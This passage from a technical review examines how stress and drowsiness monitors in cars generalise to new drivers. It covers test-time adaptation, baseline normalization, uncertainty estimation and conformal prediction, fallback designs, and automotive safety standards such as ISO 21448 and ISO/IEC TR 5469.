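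All these accuracies are probably higher than the methods would reach on a truly unseen dataset, because Wang and colleagues stopped each training run when accuracy on the held-out dataset was highest. A carmaker could not do this. WOODS shows how much such a choice can raise measured accuracy. If Wang and colleagues treated every method the same way, the comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the accuracies themselves.

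Some of the figures also conflict. A network's overall accuracy must lie between its accuracy on drowsy windows and its accuracy on awake windows. On the mental-task data, the study reports 62.4% and 73.7% for these two measures but an overall accuracy of 76.3%. The 88.4% average includes similar conflicts. Averaging the measures in different ways could explain them, but the study does not describe doing so.

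The best window length was also surprisingly short. Accuracy on the cabin-air data was 79.7% with four-second windows and 77.6% with eight-second windows, although a single breath often takes four seconds or more and drivers rated their sleepiness no more than once every 15 minutes. The network may rely on slow signal levels, which are measurable in a short window, or on details of the heartbeat. If it relies on levels, a new sensor with a different offset could cause errors.

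The method also remained sensitive to missing data, with accuracy falling from 81.8% to 54.8% when a quarter of the signal was set to zero. Training on varied datasets therefore did not replace training against sensor faults. The three losses act on features and labels, so engineers could add them to an LSTM or GRU, but Wang and colleagues tested them only on their own network.

### Adapting while the driver is in the car

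Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network while it is in use, using the unlabelled data it receives. Jang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation*, tested it on 11 people in a driving simulator. The car drifted out of its lane at random times, and the researchers labelled the three seconds of EEG before each drift by how slowly the person reacted. They trained EEGNet, the convolutional network used in the tests on imagined movement, on ten of these people and let it adapt to the eleventh.

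EEGNet contains batch-normalization layers, which rescale each feature z:

z′ = γ (z − μ) / σ + β

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the training data, and the network learns the scale γ and the shift β. Many adaptation methods replace μ and σ with values computed from the new person's data. That works badly for a driver, because successive windows mostly come from the same state. If the last 16 windows were all drowsy, their mean reflects drowsiness, and subtracting it hides the state the network should detect. Jang and colleagues therefore kept μ and σ from training and adjusted only γ and β.

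For each new window, their method

1. stores the window in a memory of 16 and removes another, based on its age and the network's confidence in it;
2. changes γ and β slightly so that the predictions for the stored windows become more confident;
3. averages the features of the stored windows that the network itself labels alert, and those it labels drowsy, and moves a running "prototype" of each state a tenth of the way towards the new average;
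4. assigns the current window to the state whose prototype it resembles more.

The whole cycle takes about 16 milliseconds on a graphics processor. It raised the average F1 score from 67.2% to 81.7%. Adjusting γ and β alone gave 75.1%, and using the prototypes alone gave 69.2%, so the two parts helped most together.

After adaptation, nine people's scores rose and two fell. One of the two was the person with the lowest score beforehand, whose score dropped from 29.5% to 28.3%.

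Other adaptation methods did far more harm. Of seven that the researchers applied to the same network, six scored below the unadapted version, and the best known, Tent, fell to 6.5%. Replacing μ and σ caused much of the harm, since Tent outperformed the unadapted network when it kept the values from training. When Jang and colleagues let their own method calculate μ and σ from each new window, its F1 score dropped to zero.

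The second step in the list is the riskiest because it makes predictions more confident whether or not they are correct. It lowers their entropy, −Σ p log p, which is 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 but 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1. For example, a network trained on driver A might give driver B, who is calm with a heart rate of 76, an 80% probability of being stressed. Lowering the entropy pushes that probability towards 100%. The wrongly labelled window then enters the prototype for stress, which makes the next calm window look stressed too.

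The experiment did not test this danger on an ordinary drive. The researchers used only sessions with at least 50 alert and 50 drowsy windows and left out windows with intermediate reaction times. On a commute where the driver stays alert, any windows in the drowsy prototype would be there by mistake. The researchers also removed blinks and muscle activity from the EEG beforehand, partly by hand.

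An LSTM for body signals usually has no batch-normalization layers, but engineers could give it an adjustable scale and shift for each input. Changing the shift for skin conductance would correct a constant offset, whether from the sensor or the driver. The correction could also remove signs of real stress, and a recurrent unit with long memory would amplify any mistake in the shift.

### Deciding when to adapt

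Adaptation can do harm, so a monitor could adapt only for drivers who seem to need it. Wang, Lamoth and Wilhelm (2026), in *AdaptStress*, built such a rule into a transformer that forecasts daily stress. Sixteen people wore a smartwatch for 10 to 15 weeks. The network used 15 daily measures of activity, sleep, heart rate and breathing to predict the watch's own stress score, which the manufacturer's software calculates mainly from heart rate and its variability. For each test person, the researchers trained the network on 14 of the others with a domain-adversarial loss and validated it on the remaining one.

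The rule for deciding whether to adapt the network starts with the results of earlier adaptation attempts. After at least three attempts, the network adapts if adaptation improved the forecasts by more than 2% on average and does not adapt if it made them more than 5% worse. Without such a history, the rule compares the new person's data with the training data and skips adaptation if the difference is small. If the difference is large or the history is too short, the network goes through a brief trial and adapts only if the forecasts improve by more than 2%.

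To adapt, the network predicts a score from the original data and from two copies with slight noise added, then adjusts its weights so that the three predictions agree. Agreement is a weak goal, because a network that always predicted the same score would achieve it perfectly.

With five days of data, AdaptStress predicted the next day's score with an error of 0.190 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.244 for Informer, another transformer, and 0.255 for an LSTM. For forecasts further ahead, AdaptStress had a larger mean absolute error than Informer in all 12 settings. The comparison omits a simple baseline that repeats the latest score.

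The study does not compare the same network with and without adaptation, so it is unknown how much of the next-day gain came from adaptation. The network also differs from the comparison models in its design and adversarial training. The published algorithm passes over the test person's record ten times before making its final predictions for that record, so it can use data from later weeks to adjust forecasts for earlier ones, although Wang, Lamoth and Wilhelm call the method online.

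The rule would be hard to use in a car because there is no way to know whether the driver was really stressed without asking. A watch shows its stress score every day, which makes it possible to check whether adaptation helped. A car could still compare a new driver's signals with the training data, but a large difference would show only that the driver is unusual, not that adapting will help.

### Measuring against the driver at rest

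A short recording of the driver at rest gives the network a reference that doesn't depend on its own predictions. In its usual form, normalization replaces each reading x with

(x − m) / s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the driver's resting signal. Subtracting m removes the difference in resting heart rate between drivers A and B. Dividing by s helps if people whose signals vary more at rest also respond more strongly to stress. It does little for driver C, whose heart rate hardly rises under stress, unless C's resting heart rate is also unusually steady.

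*Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey, describes two ways to adjust EEG using a recording made at rest. One divides the strength of each frequency by its strength at rest. The other gives the network the resting recording as a second input, and the network learns what to subtract. The second method could suit a recurrent network that takes in raw pulse waves, because people's pulse waves differ in more than level and size.

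Few studies have directly measured what normalization adds. In *Machine Learning-Based Stress Detection Using Robust HRV Features and Person-Specific Normalization*, Fecke and Rehof (2026) scaled 70 heartbeat features against short baseline recordings from each person. Their models did better than comparable earlier ones on new people in WESAD and the office-work dataset, but they had also made the features more robust to missed heartbeats, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of normalization. For recurrent networks, the closest evidence is the 2022 LSTM study mentioned earlier. It used such scaling and lost little accuracy on new people, but it did not test the same network without scaling.

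Whether normalization helps can depend on the choice of baseline. In the simulator study by Avramidis and colleagues, neither the first minute of driving nor an earlier practice drive gave a good baseline. With the first minute as the baseline, predicted stress rose over time even during free driving, when nothing stressful happened, because the sensors had drifted.

A baseline also hides any condition that is already present when it is recorded. Suppose a driver's heart rate is 70 when alert and 62 when drowsy. If the driver gets into the car drowsy, the monitor stores 62 as normal and detects no change while the drowsiness lasts. After a coffee, the heart rate returns to 70, and the monitor may classify the increase as stress. The people who slept less than six hours before their drive would have posed this problem, since many were presumably tired from the start.

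Updating the baseline during the drive corrects sensor drift but can hide gradual changes in the driver. If a heart rate falls steadily from 70 to 62 beats per minute over an hour, and the monitor subtracts a running average with a time constant of ten minutes, the drop in the network's input never exceeds about 1.3 beats per minute. A slower average would preserve more of the drop but also more of the sensor drift.

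Engineers could avoid part of this dilemma by storing baselines from many trips and using their median, so that one tired morning has little effect. A sudden difference between the driver's current resting values and the stored ones could then indicate tiredness, although illness, medication, a new sensor or another driver could also cause it. This method requires the car to recognise who is driving, and it cannot help someone who is on a first trip or is tired every morning.

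### Retraining on the driver's own labelled data

Fine-tuning takes a network trained on many people and continues training it on labelled windows from the new driver. Engineers use small steps and often change only the last layers, so that the network keeps most of what it learned from the other people. Unlike normalization, fine-tuning can correct for a person whose signals relate to the predicted state in a different way. In the smartwatch study, for example, more dream sleep lowered the predicted stress of one participant and slightly raised that of another. Normalization changes only the level and scale of a signal, so it can't reverse the direction of this effect for one person.

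The possible gain from training on a person's own data looks large. In *Cross-Modality Investigation on WESAD Stress Classification* (2025), a small transformer was on average 27.8 percentage points more accurate across eight channels of body signals and movement when the people in the test data were also in the training data. The study cautions that such a gap may reflect similarities within one recording session as well as real personal patterns. The personal models on public highways had the same weakness.

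Gains over longer periods are smaller. Wang, Lamoth and Wilhelm describe an earlier study in which Jaques and colleagues followed 69 people for 30 days and predicted the next day's mood, stress and health. Models with personal layers or similar adjustments had errors 13% to 22% lower than general models did. In the study of everyday emotions by Kunc and colleagues, a person's own early data also helped only a little.

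In the manoeuvre study, Tonutti and colleagues trained a recurrent network on labelled simulator clips and obtained an F1 score of 82.0%. Starting from weights trained on real-car data raised the score to 90.8%. However, the simulator dataset had only 113 clips. If the researchers set aside 15% for testing, as they did with the real-car data, the test set had about 17 clips, and the improvement amounts to one or two clips. The people in the test clips also appeared in the training data.

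The main obstacle to adapting a network to a new driver is the shortage of labels. A driver who rates sleepiness every five minutes supplies 12 labels in an hour, most of them probably "alert". The last layer of a network with 64 hidden units and two classes has about 130 weights, far too many to fit reliably to 12 labels. Engineers could instead adjust only the alarm threshold, or add a penalty that keeps the weights close to their original values. Asking for ratings can also wake a drowsy driver, which changes the state the car is measuring.

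Fine-tuning can also affect the network's stability, depending on which weights it changes. An echo state network stays stable because fine-tuning changes only its output weights. Fine-tuning the recurrent weights of an LSTM can raise ρ(A) above 1, in which case a guaranteed recovery time no longer holds. A robustness certificate becomes invalid when any weight that affects the prediction changes, including the scale and shift that test-time adaptation adjusts. Engineers would have to recalculate both the recovery time and the certificate after each update. Approval also becomes harder because the network in the car is no longer the one the manufacturer tested.

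## Detecting unreliable predictions and falling back to a safe action

A network will sometimes be wrong even after training on faulty signals and adapting to its driver, and the car has no correct answer to compare its estimate with. It can still look for signs that an estimate is unreliable and stop acting on it. A running system can apply four checks, roughly in this order:

| Check | Example it can catch | What it can miss |
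|---|---|---|
| Signal quality | A hand leaves the steering-wheel electrode | A clean signal from an unfamiliar driver |
| Distance from the training data | A heart rate higher than any in training | Concept shift, where a familiar-looking signal means something else |
| The network's own uncertainty | A window on the border between calm and stressed | Any shift that makes the network confidently wrong |
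| Agreement with a second method or sensor | One sensor fails | An error that both share |

A change in class frequencies can get past all four, because each window still looks normal.

### Signal quality

Simple rules can reject a bad signal before it reaches the network. *Multi-site PPG* (2026), a dataset from wearable sensors, excluded ECG windows with missing values, a poor quality score, a heart rate outside 40 to 180 beats a minute or very irregular intervals between beats. These rules removed about 16% of the windows, most of them from two participants. In a car, a monitor with a similar average rejection rate could work for most drivers but be off almost all the time for a few, such as those with an irregular heartbeat.

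Other checks run several heartbeat detectors on the same ECG and measure how often they find the same beats. *Analysis of Autonomic Regulation in Cancer Survivors During Daily Physical Activity* (2026) points out that this approach may fail under strong motion, when the detectors become inaccurate. It also notes that most quality measures do not test whether the accepted signal gives a reliable heart rate or heart rate variability. A single missed beat can double the measured heart rate variability of an otherwise clean window.

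Wang (2026), in *CITRUS*, measured the effect on heart rate using a sensor ring. On windows with motion, an LSTM was off by an average of 14.39 beats a minute. Wang's own system estimates the reliability of each reading and then accepts, holds or rejects it. Reporting only the most confident half of the motion windows reduced the system's average error from 10.8 to 6.2 beats a minute, but left the other half with no reported heart rate. An average error of 6.2 beats is still large compared with the 14 to 16 beat rise under stress for drivers A and B in the earlier example.

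Some wristbands supply only a heart rate, not the raw pulse signal. *Towards a Real-Time Warning System for Detecting Inaccuracies in Photoplethysmography-Based Heart Rate* (2025) describes a proof of concept for detecting inaccurate periods from the heart rate alone.

### Distance from the training data

A distance check measures how unusual a window is compared with the training data. Checking one feature at a time is not enough. Suppose heart rate and breathing rate have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data, and a new window has a heart rate 1.5 standard deviations above average and a breathing rate 1.5 below. Neither value is unusual, but the combination is. The Mahalanobis distance d takes the correlation into account:

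d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Here a and b are the two features' deviations from average, and r is the correlation between the features. The distance is 4.7 for this window, but it would be only 1.6 if both features were 1.5 standard deviations above average.

Engineers can apply the same idea to the numbers inside a network, such as its hidden state. *TS-OOD* (Gungor, Rios and colleagues, 2025) trained three types of network on half of the classes in each of 13 time-series datasets, then tested whether detectors could recognise the other half as unfamiliar. Most detectors did poorly. The best modelled the network's internal features for each familiar class and measured how badly a new sample fitted. The fastest detectors needed about 0.2 milliseconds per sample, so computing time was not an obstacle.

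Detection was clearly worst with the LSTM, possibly because tanh compresses extreme values. A unit with an input weight of 1 and an initial state of 0 outputs 0.995 for a reading of 3 and 1.000 for a reading of 10, so an impossible reading can leave almost the same hidden state as a merely high one. Checking the input signals as well as the hidden state therefore makes sense with a recurrent network.

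The test used new classes rather than new people, so it does not show how well these detectors would recognise a new driver. A distance check can also accept a driver whose state the network estimates wrongly. If the network was trained only on driver A, for example, B's resting heart rate of 76 is close to A's stressed windows at 72, so the network may classify B as stressed when B is at rest. Conversely, the check can reject a driver who is unlike anyone in the training data but whose estimates are correct.

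### The network's own uncertainty

The simplest measure of uncertainty is the probability a classifier gives to its answer. Unfortunately, this can be high for a wrong answer. Suppose the network trained on A calculates the probability of stress from the heart rate x as

1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 65)/3))

For B at rest, the result is 97.5%. The formula gives a more confident answer the further x is from 65, whether or not the training data contained such values.

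A deep ensemble adds a second source of information. Engineers train several networks from different random starting weights and treat disagreement between them as extra uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout imitates this with one network by repeating each prediction with different units switched off. If each network also predicts the variance of its own error, the total is

total variance = average predicted variance + variance between the predictions

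The first term mostly reflects noise in the data, and the second reflects what the networks could still learn from more data. Neither term reliably reveals concept shift, because five networks trained only on A could all agree that B is stressed.

Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*, compared eight techniques on two PPG tasks, detecting an irregular heartbeat and estimating blood pressure. The best technique depended on the task, how the researchers expressed the uncertainty and how they scored it. They recommend checking reliability within small groups of predictions, because an average over the whole test set can hide failures in some groups.

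### Turning past errors into an interval

Conformal prediction uses past errors to calculate an interval with a stated coverage, the share of true values that should fall inside it. Engineers run the trained network on labelled calibration data kept out of training. For 90% coverage with 99 calibration windows, they sort the absolute errors and take the 90th smallest as q. The interval for a new window is the network's estimate plus or minus q.

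If the new window comes from the same source as the calibration windows, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than q. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that the new window could just as well have been one of the calibration windows.

Suppose a network's heart-rate errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 beats a minute. The 90% interval is then ±8.2 beats. For a new driver whose errors have a standard deviation of 10, the same interval covers only about 59% of the true values, and 90% coverage would require ±16.4 beats. If the standard deviation stayed at 5 but the estimates were on average 10 beats too high, coverage would be 36%. In both cases the car would still display ±8.2, so the driver could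 not tell from the display that the interval had become unreliable.

Adding such drivers to the calibration data corrects only the average coverage. If one driver in ten has typical errors of 10 and the rest have typical errors of 5, the interval widens to about ±9.0 and covers 93% of the true values for the majority and 63% for the others, or 90% overall. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that coverage falls short when a harder-to-predict group becomes more common in use, and proposes weighting each group's calibration data to match the new mix. To apply this method, a car would have to infer the driver's group from unlabelled signals.

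For a classifier, the method produces a set of classes instead of an interval. If the set contains both "calm" and "stressed", the estimate is of no use to the car. For heart rate, the basic method produces an interval of the same width for every window, so the width cannot be used to identify a bad window. Engineers can make the interval wider for uncertain windows by dividing each calibration error by the network's own uncertainty.

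Tests on real data confirm that coverage can fall far below its target. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a medical study that did not use time series, five models with a target of 90% covered 21% to 25% of cases from another group of patients. Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, sorted EEG events into six classes with a target of 80%. When they split the data at random, the basic method covered 53%, and a version that relies on the calibration samples most similar to the new one covered 87%. When the test patients were new, every method fell well short of its target. The 53% is puzzling because a random split should make the data exchangeable, so something other than unfamiliar patients must have lowered the coverage.

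### Correcting the interval during a drive

Online methods adjust the interval as true answers arrive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed an update that, for a 90% target, takes the form

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ (0.1 − miss(t))

Here α(t) is the error rate used to choose the current interval, miss(t) is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the correction. With γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises α by 0.001.

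For the new driver with errors of 10, the interval would need roughly 40 true answers, based on the average change, to widen from ±8.2 to ±12.9, which covers 80%. At one answer every five minutes, that takes over three hours. A larger γ makes the interval adapt faster but change abruptly. With γ = 0.1, for example, a single miss lowers α from 0.1 to 0.01.

Later work removes some of the limits. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) drops the assumption that the size of the shift is known, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) speeds up the correction by also revising earlier predictions. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) handles answers that arrive late. According to *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026),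 delay can make a correction overshoot because the system makes several more predictions before the effect of an update becomes visible.

A car could sometimes check a heart rate estimated from camera video against an ECG from the steering wheel, but to check a stress prediction, it would have to ask the driver. The method in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) suits this situation better than the others because it calibrates predictions for a new unit with data from other units, and allows the new unit's true values to be missing. In a car, it could use other drivers' labelled recordings, though these would help little with a driver who differs from all of them.

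### Whether uncertainty rises when accuracy falls

An uncertainty estimate is most useful if it rises when the network starts making more mistakes. Foltyn, Deuschel and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the robustness of multimodal task load estimation models*, tested this with 46 people who did a memory task and a simulated drive. They trained models to tell high from low task load on the memory task, then tested them on both tasks. One model combined convolutional layers with a GRU.

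Their rejection ratio measures whether the errors are among the most uncertain predictions. The researchers replaced predictions with the correct answers, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how fast the error fell. A ratio of 1 means that all the errors came first, and 0 means that ranking by uncertainty was no better than a random order. The ratio fell in the driving task, although classification from most body signals improved. Stable accuracy is therefore not evidence that uncertainty still identifies errors. The ratio fell least with late fusion, which trains a separate model for each signal and averages their outputs. The context suggests that calibration also got worse in the driving task, although the researchers write that the calibration error "decreases", which would literally mean an improvement.

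Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, trained convolutional networks to estimate blood pressure from PPG signals and tested them on new patients from the same source and on four outside datasets. The table shows results for systolic pressure, in mmHg, with one of the outside datasets.

| | Same source | Outside dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, average error | 12.8 | 19.3 |
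| Single network, stated uncertainty | 10.9 | 12.6 |
| Ensemble, average error | 12.3 | 16.8 |
| Ensemble, disagreement between networks | 4.0 | 10.7 |

The single network's error grew by 51%, but its predicted uncertainty grew by only 15%. The network was already overconfident before this increase. It predicted a standard deviation of 10.9, which for normally distributed errors implies a mean absolute error of about 8.7, and its actual error was larger. Disagreement within the ensemble grew much more than the single network's predicted uncertainty, to 2.7 times its earlier value.

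Conformal recalibration also helped. Moulaeifard and colleagues scored each interval by its width plus a penalty for missing the true value, so lower scores are better. On the outside dataset, recalibration improved the ensemble's score from 99.6 to 89.1, still much worse than its 62.2 on the familiar source. None of these networks was recurrent, so the exact figures may not carry over to an LSTM in a car.

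*Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (Qiu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a complete driver monitor. Its network combines a cabin camera with heart rate and skin conductance to classify the demand on the driver as high or low. A second model, the gate, estimates whether each prediction is correct and withholds the doubtful ones. The gate uses the network's confidence, the signal quality and any disagreement between the prediction from the camera alone and the prediction from all sensors together.

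Without the gate, the network wrongly classified 17.4% of high-demand windows as low. The gate reduced this to 5.3%, and the system still gave an answer for 84% of all windows. Withholding the same share of answers at random would have reduced the error only to 14.7%, and withholding the least confident answers would have reduced it to 10.3%, so combining several checks worked better than relying on confidence.

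However, the high-demand windows that the system missed or withheld an answer for still added up to 18.0%. The gate turned most of the misses into withheld answers, which is safer only if the car then does something useful. Misses were also easy to avoid, because about 89% of the windows were high demand and a system that always answered "high" would miss none. Predicting from the driving scenario alone gave almost the same macro-F1 as the network (0.737 against 0.744). Thresholds chosen on validation data drifted for some combinations of person and scenario, so the gate itself is vulnerable to distribution shift.

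### Comparing the network with a second system

In a 2021 paper for the TEACHING project, Bacciu and colleagues proposed a plausibility check for the recurrent network's output. One or more redundant systems make the same estimate as the network, using either a different algorithm on the same inputs or different sensors. A comparison system then checks whether the network's output is plausible. If the output is implausible and the comparison system has no basis for a decision, the car moves to a safe state suited to the situation.

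The amount of redundancy needed depends on the robustness zones described earlier. If the network stays highly accurate in a large zone around the test samples, a simple second system may be enough, but a less robust network needs several. All the systems and the comparison have to finish in time for the car to react. The paper describes this design but does not test it.

Checking whether two classifiers disagree catches fewer errors when they tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose two binary stress classifiers are each wrong in 10% of windows. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of windows and they disagree in 18%. If the same windows are difficult for both, they might both be wrong in 6% and disagree in only 8%. The check then misses six times as many errors, but the classifiers look more reliable because they disagree less often.

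Disagreement also does not show which system is wrong. *CFD-Guided Detection of Concept Drift in Multimodal Physiologic Signals* (2026) points out that motion, posture, blood flow and sensor contact can alter a PPG signal when the ECG has not changed. It uses breathing as a third signal to help decide how much to trust the other two.

Comparing two sensors does not reveal an error when both measure correctly but the network misinterprets the measurements. An ECG and a PPG sensor would both measure B's heart rate as 76 beats per minute, and two networks trained on people like A would both classify B as stressed. A useful second method would need different information, such as B's stored resting heart rate.

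### Blocking the sport mode

In 2023, Bacciu and colleagues proposed a simpler safeguard for the TEACHING car. Engineers test the stress network in advance for each operating condition, such as a part of a city, a type of weather or a type of road. The car enables the sport mode only in conditions where the network passes, for example by geofencing, which compares the car's position with a map of approved areas. It treats every other condition as unsafe and stays in the relaxed mode, which needs no help from the passenger.

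This default is sensible because missing data restricts the system instead of creating a risk. If engineers have never tested the network in snow, the sport mode stays off in snow. The only drawback is a less enjoyable ride, provided that the relaxed mode is safe without help, which the paper assumes.

But a list of approved roads and weather conditions does not detect an unfamiliar passenger. Suppose the network passed its tests with 30 people on a stretch of motorway, and the next passenger takes a beta blocker that keeps the heart rate low under stress. The car enables sport mode because the road and weather are on the list. If the network then wrongly classifies the passenger as calm because of the steady heart rate, the car relies on someone who may be unable to help. A loose electrode can also make the predictions unreliable on an approved road.

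Bacciu and colleagues also mention a stricter rule based on the passenger's signals, which allows safety-critical choices only for samples close to regions where the network reached its target accuracy. If these regions were as small as the certified ones in the WESAD test, however, almost every window from a new passenger would fall outside them, and the sport mode would hardly ever be available. Larger regions would cover more passengers, including some whose signals look familiar but have a different meaning.

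The list of approved conditions could include the passenger as well as the road. The car might keep sport mode off until it recognises the passenger, has several of their resting recordings and has compared its estimates with some of their own ratings. It would still need to check signal quality throughout the drive. It should also block the mode before the situation becomes critical, because a fallback that starts during an emergency comes too late to replace the passenger's help.

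### When silence is also dangerous

A drowsiness warning for a driver has no fallback equivalent to the relaxed mode. If the monitor stays silent whenever its estimate is unreliable, a sleepy driver gets no warning. If it sounds the alarm instead, an alert driver may learn to ignore it. If a monitor makes one estimate a minute and withholds 16% of them, the rate in the study by Qiu and colleagues, sounding an alarm for each withheld estimate would produce about ten alarms an hour, on top of any ordinary false alarms.

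Qiu and colleagues also tried to forecast changes from low to high demand, using sequences they constructed for this purpose. A GRU gave warnings for all the changes but had a false-alarm rate of 76%, even though they chose its threshold to limit false alarms on validation data. A more cautious model still had a false-alarm rate of 68% and gave warnings for only 60% of the changes.

When a sensor fails, a car could show that monitoring is unavailable and reserve the alarm for signs of drowsiness. However, a driver may overlook a small warning light, especially when sleepy. The car could also switch to a source that does not depend on the failed sensor, such as eyelid movement, steering or the time since the last break, although each of these has its own errors.

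When a partially automated car has no reliable estimate of the driver's state, the safest response depends on the traffic, the road and who is currently driving. Before a drive, a Level 3 car can refuse to start automated driving. Once automated driving has begun, asking the driver to take over could hand control to someone who is asleep, while stopping the car can be dangerous on a busy motorway.

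## Safety standards, legal requirements and validation tests

A monitor that detects some of its own errors still misses others, and a carmaker has to show that the missed errors are rare enough before selling the car. International standards describe how to show this, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. EU regulations are binding and include a test for drowsiness warnings, but a system can pass the test even if it doesn't work at all for some drivers.

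### Faults and inadequate functions

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, deals with malfunctions such as a broken wire, a flipped memory bit or a programming mistake. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the driver could prevent it. These ratings give an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard does not cover how well a system performs when nothing is broken, and the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* keeps that exclusion.

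ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It applies when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) explain how a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, which makes the network's output inadequate and may lead the car to behave dangerously.

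In the earlier example of a passenger on a beta blocker, the triggering condition is the passenger getting into the car. The insufficiency is that the network relies on heart rate because nobody in its training data took beta blockers, and the inadequate output is "calm". Every component has worked to specification, so an engineer looking for malfunctions would find none.

Most of the shifts in earlier sections fall under ISO 21448 for the same reason. Sensor problems can fall under either standard. A broken electrode is a fault, so ISO 26262 covers it. ISO 21448 covers an electrode that works as designed but loses contact whenever the driver signals a turn.

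ISO 21448 requires engineers to test the system in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. They must show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and monitor the system after release, because traffic and users change. Bacciu and colleagues chose this standard for their recurrent network in 2021 because ISO 26262 assumes that a programmer has written down how the software behaves. Reviewers can't check an LSTM against its specification line by line, as they can with ordinary code, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a tired driver".

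It is less clear whether ISO 21448 formally applies to a stress monitor. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) reserves the standard for systems with complex sensors such as cameras and radar, and a skin electrode is a simple sensor. However, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the scope of ISO 21448 as functions that need situational awareness derived from sensors and algorithms. A car that must detect whether its passenger can take over fits that description. Because the difficulty lies in interpreting the signal, the electrode's simplicity is a poor reason not to apply the standard.

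The SAE definition of an operational design domain (ODD) lists environment, geography, time of day and road features. It allows other conditions but doesn't mention the person in the car. For a driver monitor, the ODD would also have to include resting heart rate, medication and anything else that changes the physiological signals.

### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety in any industry, classifies AI by how well engineers can show that it is safe and by what the system uses it for. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

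Class I technology can be developed and reviewed under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. No known set of methods does so for Class III. Parts of a single component can fall into different classes. For example, the software library that multiplies an LSTM's matrices may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

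The usage levels run from A to D:

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, but makes no automatic decisions, as in some diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can decide automatically |
| B2 | Used only during development, for a function that cannot |
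| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because engineers have separated the two |

Level D is the least critical, unlike in ISO 26262, where D is the highest integrity level. At level D, existing standards suffice for any class of technology. At all other levels, a Class II network needs additional requirements, and a Class III network has no accepted route to approval.

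The class therefore matters, but it is open to argument. Bacciu and colleagues (2023) put deep neural networks in Class III and conclude that current standards advise against them in safety-critical roles. The published report also allows for Class II. A carmaker could claim Class II for a stress network if it can name the tests and safeguards that would make the network safe enough, which is hard to do for new drivers.

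### The level of a stress estimate

Bacciu and colleagues assign the stress predictor to level D when it affects only comfort. If the automated car can drive everywhere without help, a wrong estimate may annoy the passenger but cannot cause an accident, because the system remains safe in every driving style. They assign the predictor to level C when the car allows sport mode only for a passenger who is fit to take over. Enabling sport mode for a stressed passenger increases the demand on the car's safety systems, and a change in demand is the technical report's example of level C.

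The fallback of blocking sport mode changes the network's usage level as well as the car's behaviour. None of the network's remaining choices can cause harm, so its use returns to level D, where even a Class III network is acceptable. This means the usage level of the same network can be C on one road and D on another.

Both assignments can be challenged. The 2023 paper worked from a draft whose definition of level D, worded almost identically to level C, still allows an indirect effect on safety. The published version allows no effect at all. A predictor that chooses between slow and fast driving affects how often the emergency brake has to act, unless the driving system enforces the same safety margin for every style. Level D therefore requires separating the two systems, not just calling the function "comfort".

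Level C may be too lenient for the takeover case. The report describes it as including AI that provides extra risk reduction and is not critical if it fails. If the car automatically decides whether to rely on a passenger based on the stress estimate alone, a failure of that estimate could well be critical, which sounds more like A1. Level C is easier to defend if the car also checks that the passenger's eyes are open and hands are on the wheel, so that the stress estimate is one safeguard among several.

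### The state of the standards in December 2026

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, third edition | Malfunctions | Draft; 12-week ballot on parts 8 and 10 began 14 October 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published December 2024; under revision |
| ISO 8800-1 | Terms and concepts for a new series on AI in vehicles | Project registered 7 October 2026 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Automated driving at Levels 3 and 4 | Published April 2025; to be revised |
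| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Functional safety and AI, including requirements | In development; comments on the draft of part 3 closed 11 April 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Robustness of neural networks, overview | Published 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Robustness of neural networks, formal methods | Published 2023 |

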